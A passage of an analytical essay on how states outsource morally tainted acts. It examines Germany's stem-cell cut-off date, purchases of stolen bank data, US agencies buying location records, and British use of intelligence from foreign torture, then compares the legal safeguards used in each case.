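Taupitz himself objects that the cut-off excludes too much. Taking part from Germany in deriving cells abroad was already a crime, so the cut-off adds protection only where a foreign laboratory derives a line on its own initiative, hoping to sell it to Germans later. He thinks this is unlikely, since demand is worldwide and laboratories can copy existing lines as often as they like. Yet the cut-off gives a researcher who wants a newer line no chance to show that her order did not cause an embryo to be destroyed.

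His own account of the old lines weakens this argument. Laboratories had grown them on layers of animal cells, so using them in patients risked infection, and some lines had changed genetically. Foreign owners also claimed rights over results and unpublished data, although newer lines were freely available elsewhere. If researchers need better lines, not just more copies of old ones, somebody has to derive them. Germany's share of the demand was small, so the cut-off probably saved few embryos, but the fact that lines can be copied doesn't mean it saved none.

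### What happens when the date moves

By 2008 German researchers were falling behind. They could not use the newer stem-cell lines, and they feared prosecution if foreign partners used them in joint projects. On 11 April parliament voted by 346 to 228 to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007. A United Press International report, *Germany allows more stem-cell use* (2008), said this raised the number of available lines from 40 to 400.

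Parliament set the new date before 9 May 2007, when a committee held a hearing on changing the law, so that no laboratory could have derived an eligible line in response. Taupitz considers this precaution excessive. He doubts that anyone abroad would have derived a line because of a German committee debate, particularly when the German market was so small.

But the move also told laboratories something about the future. The lines it admitted had waited between about sixteen months and more than six and a half years. A laboratory deriving a line in 2009 could reasonably think that parliament might admit that one too. Suppose German customers would be worth €100,000 to it, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that the date will move in time. German demand then adds €30,000 to the expected value of deriving the line, when a fully credible cut-off would add nothing. (The figures are invented.)

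This problem is hard to avoid because parliament can truthfully say at any later date that the embryos have already been destroyed. Admitting the existing lines then seems harmless, and laboratories can predict that parliament will think so. Governments have the same difficulty with tax amnesties. Each amnesty raises money from past evasion, but people who expect another have less reason to pay on time.

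Some reformers wanted the cut-off date to move forward automatically. A statement to the Bundestag hearing in 2007 objected that this would turn the cut-off into a waiting period, since every line legally derived abroad would eventually qualify. A waiting period would still reduce the incentive to derive lines for German customers a little. To a laboratory that discounts future income by 10% a year, a sale in five years is worth about 62% of a sale today. The National Ethics Council suggested replacing the date with a check on whether someone in Germany had initiated each derivation. This would exclude lines ordered from Germany, but not lines from a laboratory that derived them because it expected German customers.

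Parliament has moved the date only once, which helps keep the promise believable. An American cut-off did not last as long. Congress had already barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing lines if the embryos had been destroyed before his announcement that evening, so laboratories had no time to react. The government spoke of more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 21 became available to researchers.

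Bush's rule covered only federal money. A private American company could keep deriving lines and selling them to anyone without a federal grant, whereas a German researcher who used a new line could go to prison. In March 2009, less than eight years after Bush limited funding to existing lines, President Barack Obama abolished the cut-off, but the ban on funding derivation remained. The government now regularly outsources derivation, paying for research on recent lines as long as somebody else pays to derive them. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted this as a reasonable reading of the ban.

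### Stolen bank data

German tax authorities have paid wrongdoers directly for copies of bank customers' records. According to Pfisterer's *Walking a Fine Line*, German authorities first bought such records in 2006 or 2007, from an employee of a Liechtenstein bank. The practice became widely known in February 2008, when investigators searched the home of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, who later received a suspended two-year sentence for tax evasion. A bank employee who copies and sells customers' records probably commits a crime in Germany as well as in the bank's home country. A German official could not lawfully go to Liechtenstein and copy the records himself, and would normally have to request them through treaties on legal assistance.

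The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia bought eleven sets of data from 2010 onwards for about €19.4 million, according to a written answer to the state parliament (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, *Drucksache 17/675*). The state government estimated that the purchases brought in about €2.4 billion, or roughly €124 for every euro spent.

Much of the money came from people who were afraid of being caught. The state's fact sheet, *Faktenblatt zur PK „Internationale Aktivitäten der NRW-Steuerfahndung“* (Land NRW, 2016), attributes only €240 million to extra tax found by analysing the data, and another €634 million to fines on companies. Across Germany, about 120,000 people reported themselves between spring 2010 and April 2016, which raised about €5 billion. Some of them may have had other reasons, such as other countries' pressure on Swiss banks, so the state probably overestimates what its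 purchases achieved. But even the €240 million was more than thirteen times what the state had paid by then.

The main objection is that the state encourages the crime. Pfisterer writes that German authorities paid generously and so created a "business model" that may tempt other bank employees. He also cites an interview with the president of the Federal Tax Court, published under a headline pointing out that torture can be very effective too.

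How much theft the purchases cause depends on what else a thief could do with the data. A senior prosecutor in Koblenz argued that payment does not create the incentive to steal, since a thief can also blackmail the bank or its customers. But blackmail is much riskier than selling to a government, and tax authorities have few rival buyers for this kind of data, so the replacement argument is weak here.

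On the other hand, many of the people whose records were stolen were evading tax, whereas the families evicted for timber had done nothing wrong. A tax authority that buys stolen records is also trying to enforce the law, as police are when they pay an informer. That seems to make the purchase easier to justify, although the thief also takes the records of customers who paid all the tax they owed.

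In *2 BvR 2101/09* (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint from people whose home the authorities had searched because of the Liechtenstein records. The court found nothing unconstitutional in basing the suspicion needed for a search on such data. It reasoned that the rules on gathering evidence bind public authorities, not private individuals, so evidence that a private person obtained illegally is usable in principle. The informant had approached Germany's foreign intelligence service himself, and no German authority had caused him to take the data.

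The court did not decide whether the officials who bought the data had broken the law. The lower courts had assumed for the sake of argument that they had, and still allowed the search. The court said that the constitution requires courts to exclude evidence after serious, deliberate or arbitrary breaches in which officials systematically ignore basic rights, but it saw no sign of such breaches in this case.

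This left open what would happen if the purchases became routine. In *VGH B 26/13* (2014), the constitutional court of another German state, Rhineland-Palatinate, heard the case of a man whose name was in data the state had bought in 2012. He said the state had paid €4 million, and the finance ministry said the data represented more than €500 million in evaded tax. He argued that because Germany now bought such data routinely, the theft was in effect the state's own act.

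The court rejected his complaint. The seller had acted on his own initiative, there had been only a few earlier purchases, and a thief could not count on finding a buyer. But it warned that these facts could change. In future cases, courts should ask:

- how often informants make serious offers, and how often the authorities buy
- how often the authorities refuse
- whether they have dealt with the same people before
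- whether they have become more involved in obtaining the data

If the answers show enough involvement, a court could treat the informant's theft as the state's act and might have to exclude the evidence. Prosecutors and tax authorities therefore have to tell judges how they obtained the data. This legal test is unusually clear about when regular buying amounts to placing an order, but it doesn't set a number of purchases, and the judgment doesn't bind courts in other states.

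In 2015, Germany's federal parliament created a crime of dealing in stolen data, but exempted officials who acquire such data solely for use in tax or criminal proceedings. Expatica's *German region defends buying data on tax dodgers* reports that the German and Swiss governments had earlier planned a treaty banning the purchase of such data, but it never took effect.

North Rhine-Westphalia has continued to buy data on suspected tax evaders. PwC Deutschland's *NRW kauft Daten mutmaßlicher Steuersünder* (2025) describes the state's purchase of more than a terabyte of data on clients of companies in offshore tax havens. By October 2026 the state had identified 398 suspicious cases with a link to Germany, according to n-tv's *NRW findet fast 400 Verdachtsfälle von Steuerbetrug* (2026). After so many purchases, someone thinking of stealing such data has much better reason to expect a buyer than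 the Liechtenstein employee had.

### Location records

When American government agencies buy location records, the seller may be doing nothing illegal. Many phone apps record their users' movements and pass the data to brokers, who sell it to advertisers and other customers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts only the government, prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied it to location records held by phone companies.

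Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a week or more of such records. The majority thought that a person reasonably expects the government not to compile a detailed history of his movements, even though a company already holds the records.

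But the investigators in that case had forced the company to hand over the records, and the court said nothing about buying them. In a memo to Congress published in January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. It kept data about devices in the United States separately, and had permitted staff to search it five times in two and a half years. In March 2023 the director of the FBI told senators that the bureau had once bought location data derived from internet advertising, but was no longer doing so.

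These admissions don't show how useful the data were. A report to the director of national intelligence, released by the government in June 2023, said that commercial data had clear intelligence value. It also acknowledged that agencies could now buy, for almost anyone, the kind of sensitive information they could once get only by targeting a particular person.

Complicity does not fully explain what is wrong with this, since a broker may have broken no law. A stronger objection is that the purchase defeats the purpose of the warrant rule. If the rule exists to stop the government from tracking people without good reason, buying the records does as much harm as demanding them. Buying from a willing seller would respect the rule if its purpose were instead to stop the government from putting pressure on phone companies, but the majority's reasoning in *Carpenter* fits the first purpose much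 better.

The agencies' best reply is a version of the worry about competitiveness. They can say that anyone else, including foreign governments, can buy the same data, so a ban would leave only American officials without it. But the loss of privacy depends on who buys the data, because the FBI can arrest an American on the basis of his movements, whereas a foreign government usually can't.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. The Senate did not vote on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Montana passed its own restrictions a few months later, but they do not bind federal agencies.

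### Intelligence from foreign torture

British law forbids officials to torture anyone, but British intelligence agencies exchange information with foreign services, some of which torture people. The British agencies often can't tell how a particular statement was obtained. Usually no money changes hands, but each side expects something in return over time, so the exchange is more like regular purchases than a free benefit.

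The gains from this kind of trade are mostly secret. In a statement to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, the head of MI5 described information that Algeria had obtained from a detainee about a suspected poison plot. She said that asking the Algerians about their methods would almost certainly have got no answer and would have damaged the relationship. A timber buyer could give much the same reasons for not asking a supplier about evictions.

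Craig Murray, Britain's ambassador to Uzbekistan until 2004, made the complicity objection from inside the government. He argued that Britain should stop accepting intelligence that the Uzbek services had obtained by torture. He also thought the intelligence was worthless, because the victims said whatever their torturers wanted to hear. If he was right, Britain was becoming complicit for no benefit.

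In December 2005, in *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)*, the House of Lords unanimously held that no court may use a statement obtained by torture as evidence, whoever did the torturing. The case concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom the government had detained without trial, and a special tribunal reviewed the evidence against them. The Lords overturned a 2004 Court of Appeal ruling that the tribunal could consider a statement obtained by foreign torture if Britain had neither procured the torture nor connived at it.

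The judges did not require the government to ignore information obtained by torture, and several accepted that ministers and police could use it to find a bomb or arrest a suspect. The distinction between using it in court and using it in police work is defensible, because a court that relies on a tortured man's words gives them official approval, while an officer who searches for a bomb may save lives. But governments want the intelligence mainly to prevent attacks, so excluding it from court probably does little to reduce demand for it.

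The judges also disagreed about what should happen when nobody can establish how a statement was obtained. They decided by four to three that the tribunal should exclude the statement only if it was more likely than not to have been obtained by torture. The minority would have excluded it whenever a real risk of torture remained. Lord Bingham, in the minority, pointed out that a detainee who can't see the evidence can hardly prove where it came from. So in practice the majority's rule gives the government little reason to investigate how a statement was obtained.

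The government's current guidance, known as *The Principles*, took effect in January 2020. It prohibits British officials from soliciting, encouraging or condoning torture. If they receive intelligence they didn't request and believe it came from a mistreated detainee, they have to tell senior staff, and the government must consider how to avoid giving the foreign service the impression that it approves. This requirement reflects the risk that accepting information repeatedly can encourage a supplier even if nobody asks for it, but the guidance does not automatically end the exchange when that happens. An independent commissioner, usually a senior judge, reviews how officials apply the guidance.

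### Comparing the safeguards

The four cases contain four main kinds of safeguard. The table shows what each one does about the forms of outsourcing when officials apply it properly.

| | Ordering the act | Buying regularly | Buying existing stock | Benefiting without paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Blocks it | Blocks purchases of new output | Allows it for stock made before the date | Blocks it for new output if the rule also covers use |
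| Ban on commissioning | Blocks it | Allows it, unless repeated buying counts as an order | Allows it | Allows it |
| Limit on use | Makes the product less useful | Makes the product less useful | Makes the product less useful | Makes the product less useful |
| Disclosure | Exposes it | Reveals how often it happens | Helps to prove when the stock was made | Exposes it if officials record what they receive |

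A ban on commissioning is the easiest safeguard to accept because the buyer gives up least. German officials did not ask anyone to copy bank records, and still collected billions of euros. But after several sales, a supplier no longer needs to be asked. The Rhineland-Palatinate judgment and the British guidance both try to address this by considering what repeated dealings encourage, but neither sets an exact point at which the dealings have to stop.

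A cut-off date deals with repeated buying much better, but it suits only products that stay useful. Researchers can use a stem-cell line for years. An old location record does not help an agency follow a suspect today, and intelligence about a planned attack is useless once the attack has happened. Bank data stay useful longer, but only until the tax authority loses the right to claim the money. The agencies in these cases want a continuing supply, which a cut-off is designed to prevent.

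Limits on use apply however the buyer got the product, so they can cover free benefits that a ban on purchases would miss. They reduce demand more if they cover the use the buyer cares about most. Excluding stolen bank data from every tax and criminal case would remove nearly all of its value to a tax authority. But a security service can still do most of what it wants with statements obtained by torture if the only limit is that courts can't admit them as evidence.

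The other safeguards depend on disclosure, though disclosure alone blocks nothing. The German stem-cell register lets outsiders check which lines researchers are using. A court can't count earlier purchases of bank data if officials keep them secret. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia told its parliament that it could give only limited information even about completed purchases, and mentioned arrest warrants that Switzerland had issued (kleineAnfragen, *Effekte des Ankaufs und der Verwertung von Steuer-CDs*). Secrecy may be necessary to protect an informant, but it also hides how habitual the state's purchases have become.

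The safeguards that prevent the most wrongdoing tend to disadvantage the buyer most. Germany's cut-off probably prevented its researchers from creating demand for new cell lines, but it left them with ageing ones while their competitors used better cells. In 2006 the German Research Foundation reported that German researchers were almost absent from the world's publications on human embryonic stem cells, and that some scientists were avoiding the field.
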